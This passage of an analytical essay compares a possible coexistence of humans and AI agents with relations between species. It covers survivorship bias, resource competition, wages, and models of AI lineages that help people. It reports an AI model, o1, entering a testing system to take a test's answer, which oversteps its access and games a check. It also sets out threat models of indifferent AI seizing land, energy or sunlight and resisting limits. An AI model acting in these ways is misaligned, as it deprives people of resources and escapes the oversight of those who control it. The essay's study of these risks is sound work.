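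People deliberately made mountain gorillas an exception. The gorillas' status has improved from Critically Endangered to Endangered on the Red List, the main international register of threatened species. Other large animals have also benefited from changes in human behaviour. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, and they attribute the recovery of large animals there to greater tolerance. Wolves still kill livestock, so neither usefulness to people nor a separate niche explains their return very well. However, most such recoveries have happened in rich countries.

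### Survivorship bias

The table cannot show how often weaker lineages last, because of survivorship bias. Living examples of coexistence are the ones that worked, and many failures left nothing to study. The table includes failures for contrast, so their share of the rows does not measure how often lineages fail.

Palaeontologists study this problem with birth–death models, in which each lineage has some chance of splitting in two and some chance of dying out. Suppose that both happen at a rate of 0.1 per million years. The probability that a lineage still has living descendants after t million years is then

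1 / (1 + 0.1t)

After 100 million years, one in eleven of the original lineages survives, or about 9%. Because splits and deaths balance, the original lineages still have one descendant each on average, so the survivors average about eleven. Anyone who saw only the survivors would think that lineages tend to flourish, although ten out of eleven had died out and the rest had survived by luck.

*Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* compares a group's survival from the distant past to a gambler avoiding ruin. The survivors are a small and unusual subset. In *History is written by the victors*, Budd and Mann (2018) argue that long-lived groups probably diversified unusually fast at first. Their later return to an ordinary rate can then be mistaken for a real slowdown in evolution.

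Survivorship bias can also make old lineages look tough. An extinction removes the more fragile lineages, so the survivors should do better in the next one than their age alone would predict. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (2026) tested this with fossils and concluded that the effect was real. Because few old genera lasted until the later extinctions, the study pooled all the genera alive at a given time instead of using only those that had just appeared. The cyclostomes' long survival is therefore better evidence about cyclostomes than about weaker competitors in general.

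Humanity's long survival is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the risk of extinction was low or that our ancestors were lucky. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* estimates our species' natural risk of extinction from how long it has lasted, and considers the objection that only a species that had survived long enough to do science could make the estimate.

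Survivorship bias distorts comparisons much less when researchers can see both outcomes. Some cicadas still carry *Hodgkinia* and others do not, so researchers can ask what differs between them. They still cannot use such comparisons to work out how often weaker lineages survive.

### The argument from indifference

Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a more optimistic argument in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. The essay supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of people, seeks power and has goals its makers did not intend. Brennan-Marquez disputes the common assumption that such a system would use its power against humans, arguing that relations between powerful agents with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference.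 The examples given are human relations with bees, jellyfish and plankton.

Brennan-Marquez argues that the comparison with animals holds even though AGI would be far more capable than any animal, because greater capability makes avoidance easier as well as destruction. If people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, they might still prefer a version that let divers deal with only the few in their way. The choice depends on which option is easier. Destruction also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the victims fight back. For this reason, criminal gangs and large companies often divide a market instead of trying to wipe each other out.

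Brennan-Marquez then offers some rough probabilities, based on relations between species:

| AGI's goals compared with ours | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 5% | About 0% |
| In direct conflict | 25% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 70% | 2–3% |

Together these give about 8%, close to the essay's stated total of 9%. The essay's written-out sum, however, uses 50% for catastrophe under conflict, which would give about 15%. After allowing for the chance that power-seeking, misaligned AGI never appears, Brennan-Marquez estimates 1–3% and calls the numbers "intelligent guesswork".

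### Does the argument hold?

Most pairs of species barely interact. *Explorability and the origin of network sparsity in living systems* (Busiello, Suweis and colleagues, 2017) examined 83 biological networks, including food webs, communities of mutualists and networks of genes. The share of possible links that were present was about 3.8 divided by the number of members. A network of 100 species would therefore have about 4% of its possible links, and a network of 1,000 species about 0.4%.

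But each species would have about four links in either network. Adding 900 species makes a random pair less likely to interact but doesn't make any particular species safer. The many ocean species that Brennan-Marquez counts lower the base rate of conflict in the same way, and we can learn little from them about a species that shares land with people.

Indifference is also more dangerous than the essay's 2–3% suggests. Brennan-Marquez grants that people have harmed many rainforest species without caring about them. According to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?*, about one million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. That is one in eight if there are roughly eight million species, as biologists often estimate. The paper also reports that people have significantly altered about 75% of the land, and *LIFE* predicts that land-use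 change will remain the largest single threat for at least the next few decades. Threatened species may still survive, but the pressure on them is still growing.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. This is plausible if the AI wants unlimited energy and materials, but an indifferent AI need not want that much. People have left most plankton alone partly because they want very little that plankton use.

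Brennan-Marquez notes that species come into conflict mainly when they compete for resources in the same environment. People and AI agents would share a planet, and both would use energy and land, so the relevant comparison is with lineages whose resources the dominant species wants.

The other primates, our closest relatives, are one such comparison. In *The Current Status of the World's Primates*, Fernández, Kerhoas and colleagues (2021) found that 319 of 491 primate species, about 65%, were threatened with extinction, including both gorilla species, the chimpanzee, the bonobo and all 20 gibbons. Farming affected about 80% of primate species and hunting about two thirds. Part of the explanation, according to *Chocolate Bushbabies*, is that around 90% of primate species depend on forest, which farms keep replacing.

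About four fifths of the biggest plant-eating species disappeared as people spread. Svenning and colleagues report that small animals and plants lost few species over the same period, which fits Brennan-Marquez's view that most species escape harm. Many of the large mammals that died out could live in varied climates and eat varied food, but this adaptability did not save them. Of 139 surviving large mammal species in a genetic study, more than 90% showed a steep prehistoric fall in numbers.

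Brennan-Marquez's estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If direct conflict had a probability of 70% and unrelated goals 25%, the estimate would rise from 8% to about 18%. If catastrophe under conflict were also as common as extinction among the largest plant-eaters, the estimate would be about 57%. Neither figure is a forecast, because people number in the billions and, unlike mammoths, can negotiate. But relations between species in general cannot justify a low estimate either.

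The argument about the relative difficulty of destruction and avoidance has a similar weakness. Brennan-Marquez is right that capability alone does not decide between them, but a jellyfish is a threat and not a resource. A diver loses almost nothing by swimming around one. Leaving a resource alone means giving up its use, as a farmer does by not clearing a forest for a field. If AI agents wanted the electricity people use, they might find a better source, as the essay suggests, and leave the existing one alone. That would protect people only if the agents' demand had a limit, because otherwise they would have reason to use both. The threat of retaliation could also protect people, as long as it remained hard for the agents to overcome.

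### How AI agents differ from organisms

AI agents would differ from these organisms in several ways, some of which favour humans. The most worrying difference is that agents could design substitutes for whatever they still needed from people, as engineers built tractors to do the work of horses. This weakens any protection that depends on human usefulness. Organisms, by contrast, have to evolve a substitute or happen to encounter one, which is partly why plants so rarely abandoned their arbuscular fungi. Design could also help people, for instance by giving the agents a power source that takes up no farmland.

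Sudden contact also works mostly against the weaker side. The loss of large mammals was moderate in Africa and southern Asia, worse in northern Eurasia, worse still in the Americas and nearly total in Australia. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* notes that animals in Australia and the Americas had met no humans of any kind before modern humans arrived. Animals in Africa and much of Eurasia had already lived alongside earlier kinds of human. This suggests that time to adapt helped, although the regions differed in other ways.

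AI systems can change within months, far too quickly for humans to evolve in response. People can change laws, jobs and technology much faster than that, so the outcome depends on whether their institutions can keep up. The Virunga gorillas declined for decades before people protected them effectively, which isn't encouraging.

Machines need neither breathable air nor farmland, so their needs should overlap less with those of people. In the Scientific American article, the biologist Eliot Bush suggests that people might persuade machines to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to humans. But in nature, dominant organisms often need the same basic conditions as weaker ones, and this gives the weaker ones some protection. People who ruin soil or poison a river harm themselves along with other animals, which gives them some reason to stop. AI agents would have less reason to keep the air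 breathable or the soil fertile, and they would still need energy, and land for computers and power stations.

People's clearest advantage is foresight. Red squirrels could not prepare for the arrival of greys, but people can discuss a possible competitor, decide what it may own and pass laws before it becomes dominant. For now, people also build AI systems and decide which ones to copy, which is more control than any weaker lineage in the table had over its rival. Bush thinks early decisions matter most. Many animal groups arose in the Cambrian explosion more than 500 million years ago, and the ones that happened to survive shaped much of the animal life that followed.

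But law and property rights can protect people only if someone enforces them. Grauer's gorillas had legal protection too. Competition could make enforcement harder. Bush imagines two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second country grows more powerful and might take over the first, and it might eventually get rid of its own people too. A law that only the first country obeyed would not protect people in either.

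## Could humans live on resources that AI agents leave alone?

People would depend less on enforcement if AI agents mostly wanted different resources than people do. That would be niche partitioning, as when one of Gause's *Paramecium* species fed on floating bacteria and another on sunken yeast. People might also live as commensals on whatever the agents left over, as house mice live on human scraps.

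### The hopeful case

New ways of living have rarely replaced old ones entirely, and the survival of bacteria is the usual example. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss this pattern. Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, expects people to persist in a similar way, as part of something larger, though he accepts that the history of life includes collapses and die-offs. But bacteria are an enormous group, and their survival as a whole is weak evidence that any single species, such as humans, will survive.

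In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), Ugo Bardi applies Gause's principle to AI. Bardi, a chemist who wrote the essay with the AI model Claude, expects AI systems to run mainly on solar power, so they would compete with people for land. In the extreme case, solar panels would cover the Earth and nothing biological would survive. But although trees usually shade out grass, grass still grows on mountains above the treeline, where trees can't. Bardi thinks AI could face a similar limit. Solar panels work best in flat, dry, sunny places such as the Sahara and central Australia, where few people live. They do worse in wet tropical forests, monsoon regions and the far north. Bardi estimates that 30–40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for solar panels but decent for people.

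The comparison with the treeline makes cloudy land seem safer than it would be, because solar panels still produce some power under cloud, while trees cannot grow above the treeline at all. Cloudy land would be a partial refuge, like conifer forest for red squirrels, and agents that wanted enough power would cover it with panels too. Bardi grants this, but his argument depends on AI moving into space first.

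Several competing AI populations might also leave gaps that a single one would not. Dozens of plankton species can live in the same water and compete for light and the same few nutrients, although competitive exclusion suggests most of them should disappear. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton and proposed that conditions change too often for any species to finish driving out the others.

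This would help people only if they were the better competitor at least some of the time, because a species that does worst in every season still dies out. Each extra AI population would also need resources. If one population takes 30% of the land people could use, people keep 70%, but if four populations take 30% each, nothing is left. More rivals would help only if they kept one another's numbers down, as pine martens do with grey squirrels.

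### Electricity, land, water, minerals and heat

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The essay *The Cocoon* reports that the five largest data-centre companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and would probably invest more than $600 billion in 2026.

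These figures show that demand is fairly small and growing fast, but not that AI agents are taking electricity from people. Data centres also do ordinary computing, and people still order most of the work and use the results. World totals don't reveal local shortages, since a cluster of data centres can strain one region's grid while barely affecting the global figure.

The growth rate matters more than the present share. The agency's projection implies that demand doubles about every five years. In 2030, data centres would draw an average of 108 gigawatts. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, so supplying them would take about 11,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Jamaica. If demand kept doubling every five years, the solar farms would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland, about 15 million square kilometres, a little over fifty years after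 2030. Such growth rarely lasts that long, and the farms could fill deserts first, so this calculation illustrates how quickly a small overlap can grow and is not a forecast.

Better hardware would delay this. Agüera y Arcas guesses that computing could become another thousand times more efficient, which would offset about fifty years of growth at the same rate. He acknowledges that continued exponential growth would eventually use up the gain, and hopes that AI will help people develop fusion power.

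Fusion would save land but not solve the heat problem. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and extra heat equal to 1% of that would have nearly the same warming effect as human changes to the atmosphere have had so far. Solar panels would add less heat than fusion, because much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. People could not escape the heat by living somewhere else on Earth, since it would affect the climate everywhere.

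Water is easier to share. Many data centres cool with fresh water, but they could use seawater, closed loops or air if their owners paid more. Minerals are harder to share because chips and power equipment need copper, gold, tantalum, gallium and many other elements. Bardi expects AI to mine whatever people have left in the ground. People would then have to recycle the ruins of their cities, and might return to a mostly agricultural life in smaller numbers. Humanity would survive, but many people would not call this a good outcome.

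Leftovers could make up for some of the losses. AI agents might discard hardware, give off spare heat and make discoveries that people could use. The discoveries would be the most valuable, because people can use knowledge without using it up. But people cannot eat any of these things, and the agents might stop producing or sharing them for reasons that have nothing to do with people, much as sparrows lost a source of grain when people replaced horses with cars.

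### Comparative advantage

People without a niche of their own might still be able to buy what they need, if someone would pay for their work. Comparative advantage, a well-known idea in economics, is a reason to think someone would. A producer has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less other work to do it than other producers would. Even a producer that is worse than the others at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

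Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives an example in which a certain amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something she does less well. So it makes sense to employ the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at her job.

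The example works because computing power is limited and people do not need any. Smith thinks that making more of it would not remove the limit, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it, and using AI for lesser jobs would still mean giving up those more valuable uses. A 2026 Econlib article also argues that scarce computing power will make machines specialize and leave people the work that depends on judgement, physical presence and improvisation.

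But computers and people both need energy and land. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith points out that something like this happened to horses, which lost out to other uses of urban land and human time. When he reposted the article in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was that AI would "gobble up all the land and energy", and that governments should limit how much of both data centres use.

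Smith still thinks computing power may stay scarce for other reasons. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must make chips expensive. If that continues, people could keep well-paid work without government help.

### When pay falls below the cost of living

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not whether the job pays enough to live on. Suppose keeping a person alive for a day takes 100 units of energy, including the energy to grow food and heat a home, while an AI agent can do the same day's work on 10 units. If energy is the only thing that limits the number of agents, no employer will pay the person more than the price of 10 units, because an agent could do the work for that amount. The person can still find work, and the employer gains from hiring them, but the pay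 covers at most a tenth of what the person needs.

If agents later need only one unit, the most the person can earn falls to a hundredth of the cost of living. More efficient machines therefore reduce pressure on the electricity supply but also lower how much energy a day's pay can buy.

Feeding people also takes up land that could supply far more energy from solar panels. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but crops turn only a small fraction of sunlight into food. The world has roughly 1,800 square metres of cropland for each person. A solar farm on that land would yield about 18 kilowatts, or 180 times the power the person's body uses. A landowner who could sell any amount of power to AI agents would have little financial reason to grow food unless its price rose a great deal.

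Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the limit on wages into a general model. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI can do any job with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The amount of any type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to the job, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If one more unit of computing power adds A to the economy's output, then in the long run the wage W satisfies

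W ≤ A × α

for the worker's most computing-intensive task. Wages stay above zero, because each worker saves some computing power. But as the economy grows, labour's share of total income approaches zero, and almost everything goes to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo argues that machines will eventually take part in all "bottleneck" work, meaning work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. If people alone did some of it, their fixed output would hold back the rest of the economy. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay entirely human. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's conclusion that much of today's work may not be important enough to automate.

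These jobs are the closest thing in the model to the leftovers a commensal lives on. They aren't automated because they pay little compared with what automating them would cost. If the pay rose enough, it would be worth using computing power to do them.

Restrepo finds that average wages would still be higher than before AGI. This doesn't remove the subsistence problem, because the model doesn't separately account for the land and energy people need to live. Wages could buy more of most things but less food if AI's demand for land and energy made food prices rise faster than wages.

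It is also hard to tell when the cap would begin to matter. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second, or 10,000 to a million brains' worth. On those figures, capacity would have to grow at least 8,000-fold to match all 8 billion people. But a machine may need less computing than a whole brain does for a particular job, so wages in some jobs could come under pressure much sooner.

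The same paper argues that physical jobs could stay human for a long time, because moving and handling objects takes far more computing than people tend to expect. It finds that this protection lasts indefinitely only if some of the work is impossible to automate or computing power stops growing. But a limit on growth is not necessarily good for workers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can lead to both economic stagnation and a collapse in wages.

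The speed of the change matters too. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, highlight Restrepo's finding that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, but abruptly if the limits of AI's abilities do. In the second case, a single advance could affect a whole occupation at once and leave its workers little time to find other work.

The usual objection to the optimistic arguments is that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, yet their numbers collapsed. Tabarrok (2025) addresses this in *What About The Horses?*, after arguing that AGI would not make human labour worthless. The best reply is that people, unlike horses, can own machines. Someone with a share in a data centre or a solar farm could live on the income from it, however little their own work was worth. But this protects only people who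 own enough, and only while others respect their ownership.

### Space as a separate habitat

Humans and AI agents would overlap less in the resources they use if the agents left the Earth. Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is already alive, because AI systems reproduce, vary, undergo selection and use energy from their environment. Huffman (2026) writes in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?* that Haseltine also thinks space is probably a better habitat for AI than the Earth. But Haseltine writes that possible outcomes "range from extinction to partnership".

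Bardi gives the main physical reason to expect AI to move into space. A solar panel in orbit can receive about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre with no night or weather, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Minerals could come from the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where weaker gravity makes it easier to lift material into space. Companies already take the idea seriously. In a February 2026 memo described in *The Cocoon*, SpaceX argued that the Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity.

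Space also has disadvantages. Radiation damages electronics, and there is no air or water to carry heat away. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of double-sided radiators. Bardi thinks these problems are solvable, which seems reasonable for very capable AI.

A bigger concern is that agents would need energy and minerals from the Earth to build their first rockets and factories, before they could use resources in space. Bardi calls the competition for land temporary, but even a temporary shortage can wipe out a population, and people can't wait decades for farmland to become available again. The St Kilda house mouse disappeared within a decade of losing its human hosts.

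Agents in space might still compete with people. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. That makes it the obvious source of energy and material for anyone who wants a great deal of computing. Agents could leave the Earth's surface untouched and still end life on it by intercepting the sunlight.

### Would AI agents spare the Earth's sunlight?

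AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that AI would not leave the Earth alone merely because the Solar System is large. He considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay.

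Trade would not solve the problem. Arnault might enjoy a cookie, but he would not pay $77 for one if he could buy it for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain from trading sunlight to people only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence wanted than it could produce itself. Yudkowsky accepts that comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade, but objects that the theory assumes both sides will continue to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the land was sometimes worth more to them than anything its inhabitants could sell.

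The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies have little use for an AI that does a modest amount and stops. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1. When a computer security test failed to start properly, the model found another way into the testing system and retrieved the answer from there. He argues that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent.

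Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so it would be correct to predict that he will spare something for people in need. Others replied that he chooses his own causes, and an AI might not choose humanity.
- People would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. But an AI that took no interest in people would not care about the difference.
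- A superintelligence might spare the Earth to show other superintelligences, perhaps alien ones, that it was a trustworthy partner. This requires it to believe that they exist and that they would care how it treated people.
- AI might care about people slightly, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued, and a slight concern could be enough when the cost is so small. Others worried that a slight concern might be too weak to cover even that cost, or might lead an AI to keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

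Christiano's objection is the most important one because he accepts Yudkowsky's arithmetic but disputes what AI would want. In his essay, Yudkowsky aims only to show that a large Solar System is no protection if AI doesn't care about people at all, and he succeeds. He does not try to answer Christiano's objection, and he does not establish that every superintelligence would be so indifferent, or that one of them could enclose the Sun without opposition from people or other AI.

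The argument also shows why humans would not be safe just because tolerating them takes few resources. House mice are protected partly by the effort it takes to remove them, but a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun would not have to remove anyone. If its collectors left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth, people would die as a side effect.

Yudkowsky adds that human bodies need only about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly could therefore keep them alive with very few resources. But the method that used the fewest resources might not preserve the rest of the Earth.

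### Resources kept apart by nature or by law

People can rely on a natural separation even if AI agents are indifferent to them. Legal separation requires someone to make the agents, or the people who own them, obey. Most of the important resources seem to need at least some legal protection:

| Resource | What could keep it apart without rules | What rules would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nothing, on a shared grid | Reserve supplies for homes and farms |
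| Farmland | Cloud and weak sunlight, in part | Limit solar farms and data centres on it |
| Fresh water | Other cooling methods, if they are cheap | Limit how much data centres draw |
| Minerals | Mining in space, if it becomes cheaper | Reserve deposits or require recycling |
| Stable climate | Nothing, while the computing stays on Earth | Cap total waste heat |
| Sunlight | Nothing, if agents build around the Sun | Require a gap for the Earth |

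Owning resources would not always keep them with humans, because owners can sell. A farmer might sell land for a solar farm because the price is good, and each sale would make food a little scarcer for people who own no land. Smith gives two examples of markets moving resources away from people who needed them, which can happen without anyone breaking property law. Farm businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In India, growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century.

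Limits on total resource use would also protect people who own nothing. Smith suggests restricting the energy and land that data centres can use, or taxing the owners of AI, and thinks most governments would act before they let their citizens starve. That is plausible while people control governments and AI's owners depend on them. Smith also worries that AI might one day demand its own means of production. A limit would then have to bind the agents themselves, and they would have reason to oppose it if they wanted more energy than it allowed.

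## Could AI agents go on needing humans?

AI agents would have less reason to oppose limits on their energy and land if the people those limits protected were useful to them. That would be a mutualism, like the one between legumes and the bacteria that supply their nitrogen. Such partnerships tend to weaken when the stronger partner finds a substitute. Many honey-hunters, for example, relied less on honeyguide birds to find wild honey once they had hives and sugar. The survival of a partnership between people and agents would therefore depend largely on how long people could offer something that agents could not get more easily elsewhere.

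### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing pests off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so they might work for $5 worth of sugar. Grace estimates that a colony of meat ants can carry off about 70 grams of a carcass a day, which is more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria (less than 50 grams). Ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

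Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they have no way to tell ants what to do or promise them a reward. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for even five minutes. AI agents can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle. Even people with no useful skills could offer to move out of an agent's way, which might take the agent less effort than removing them by force.

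Being able to communicate with AI agents may not be enough to make them bargain with humans. People can instruct and reward dogs, but mostly own and breed them rather than bargain with them. Offering to move out of the way would also give humans little bargaining power, because an agent that could make a believable threat would not need to pay them to leave.

The most serious objection is that capable agents could build substitutes for humans. Even if ants could talk and keep their promises, people would hire them only until a machine, or a specially bred ant, could do the work for less. Agents could likewise look for a cheaper replacement for each human skill. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people do, but expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. The two sides therefore disagree more about how long trade would last than about whether it is possible. Even while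 it lasted, trade might not support people, since wages can fall below the cost of living. The Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving partner can get the larger share, offers little reassurance because it assumes that neither partner can leave.

### What AI systems need from people in late 2026

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists what AI systems get from people and their institutions, including data, energy, maintenance, evaluation and legal permission. The physical needs look hardest to meet without people, who mine the metals, run the chip factories, repair the power stations and install the servers.

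*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence, when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra explains that such a population would have its own mines, factories and chip plants, run by robots. It could maintain itself and keep growing even if a plague killed every human. No AI system could do this in late 2026, because the machines would stop as power stations and cooling systems broke down.

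Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra on the question, thinks it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. Lee points to robots and self-driving cars, which have advanced more slowly than people expected. These examples are relevant because AI's remaining dependence on humans is mostly physical, but they are weaker evidence of how fast robots would improve if AI did much of the design work.

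People would still be useful when AI first became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal, such as mining ore or launching something into space. In between, AI could survive without people but might still do better with their help, as many rhizobia do with legumes.

AI also needs some people much more than others. A few million engineers, miners and technicians could probably keep the hardware running, and their usefulness would not directly protect everyone else.

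### Helping people as insurance

Even if an AI lineage depends on people, helping them might not give it any advantage over its rivals. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology work out when it would.

In the model, a lineage consists of AI copies that share a policy, such as the members of a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either helps people, for example by providing public-health services, or spends everything it earns on making more copies. Helping uses up a share c of a copy's earnings. Lineages that multiply faster become more common. The model doesn't assume that AI systems care about people or plan ahead.

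The copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so in each generation there is a probability p that a single fault disables them all. The lineage may be able to repair itself partly, and people can also restore copies. People favour copies that have been helpful but sometimes misjudge them, so they restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

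The table shows the average number of successors each copy leaves. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m. After a shared failure, each copy leaves h_A through self-repair, plus another h_H if people restore it.

| | Shared failure | Normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | h_A + s h_H | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | h_A + (1 − s) h_H | m |

Helping is a kind of insurance, because it slows a lineage's growth a little in normal generations but benefits the lineage after a failure. Suppose that people never misjudge a copy and that the lineage can't repair itself. If none of its copies help, the lineage grows as fast as possible until the first shared failure destroys it. If some help, it grows more slowly but survives.

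Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so the most successful lineage in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Let f be the share of copies that help, and let r = 2s − 1, which is how much likelier people are to restore a helpful copy than a self-directed one. The average is then

p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − f c)]

More helping raises the first part and lowers the second. If people do better than chance at telling copies apart, the share that makes the total largest is

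f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. The second term is what Lo and Zhao call leakage: people restore some self-directed copies by mistake, so those copies benefit without helping. The third term is the lineage's ability to repair itself compared with people's ability to repair it. A lineage that is better at repairing itself gains less from human goodwill.

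### A worked example

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of generations, helping reduces a copy's earnings by 5%, and people judge copies correctly 99% of the time. Then p = 0.02, c = 0.05, s = 0.99 and r = 0.98. The insurance term is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 and the leakage term is 0.98 × 0.01/0.98 = 0.01. With no self-repair, selection therefore favours a lineage in which 39% of copies help.

If self-repair is a fifth as effective as human repair, the third term is 0.20 and the helpful share falls to 19%. The share reaches zero when self-repair is 0.39 times as effective. People would still repair the lineage more than twice as effectively as it repairs itself, but helping them would no longer bring a net benefit.

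The next table shows the same calculation with less accurate judgement.

| People's accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 0.1 of human repair | Self-repair at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With these costs and failure rates, there is no helping, even in a lineage that can't repair itself, unless judgement is at least about 78% accurate. That accuracy would be hard to reach if AI systems are hard to evaluate.

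People could do better by also rewarding copies in normal generations, with computing power or money. If the reward is a share B of a copy's normal earnings and rB is at least c, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. In the example, a reward of just over 5% would be enough, regardless of how well the lineage could repair itself. But people would have to keep control of enough resources to pay it. As AI lineages grew, 5% of their earnings could become far more than people had.

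### Benefits that every lineage shares

Helping people can make them healthier, richer and better at maintaining data centres. This benefits every AI lineage that uses those data centres, including lineages that did nothing to help. Self-interest may therefore give a lineage less reason to help people than it gives a farmer to look after the soil.

If people restored copies without regard to how they behaved, a helpful lineage would lose growth by helping and gain no advantage over its rivals. Suppose it gave up 5% of its growth in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, its size relative to a self-directed rival would fall to about 8% of what it was at the start. With a new generation every three months, that would take less than 13 years.

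Legumes partly solve the same problem by imposing sanctions. People would likewise have to direct their help to particular AI lineages instead of supporting AI in general, which makes mutualism with AI more demanding than dependence alone.

### How AI could stop needing human help

Lineages might improve self-repair by putting resources into it. Lo and Zhao compare what a lineage gains from using resources to help people with what it gains from using them to build its own repair capacity. In the worked example, if human repair provides one successor per restored copy, each unit of resources put into helping yields 19.6 units of extra repair when a failure comes. As long as a unit put into self-repair yields less than that, selection favours helping. Once it yields more, selection favours putting all the resources into self-repair, and the favoured amount of helping falls straight to zero.

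Helping can also disappear without any new technology if the number of copies grows. Suppose that people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and that self-repair starts at a tenth of the human repair available per copy. The helpful share is then 29%. If the number of copies doubles, each gets half as much human repair, so self-repair rises to a fifth of human repair and the helpful share falls to 19%. If the number quadruples, helping stops. This applies best to hardware, because a technician can work on only one machine at a time, while one software fix can restore every copy.

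People might also stop checking which AI systems have been helpful, because checking takes effort and people who don't check can benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao model checkers and non-checkers as two inherited types, and find that the checkers die out if everyone shares the benefits equally. If checkers get some private benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it from the start.

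This part of the analogy is hard to take literally, because people don't inherit a habit of auditing AI, and governments can pay inspectors out of taxes. But the incentive problem is real, because a country that paid for careful checks would make AI safer for countries that did not, and each might prefer to let others pay.

### When some help is too little

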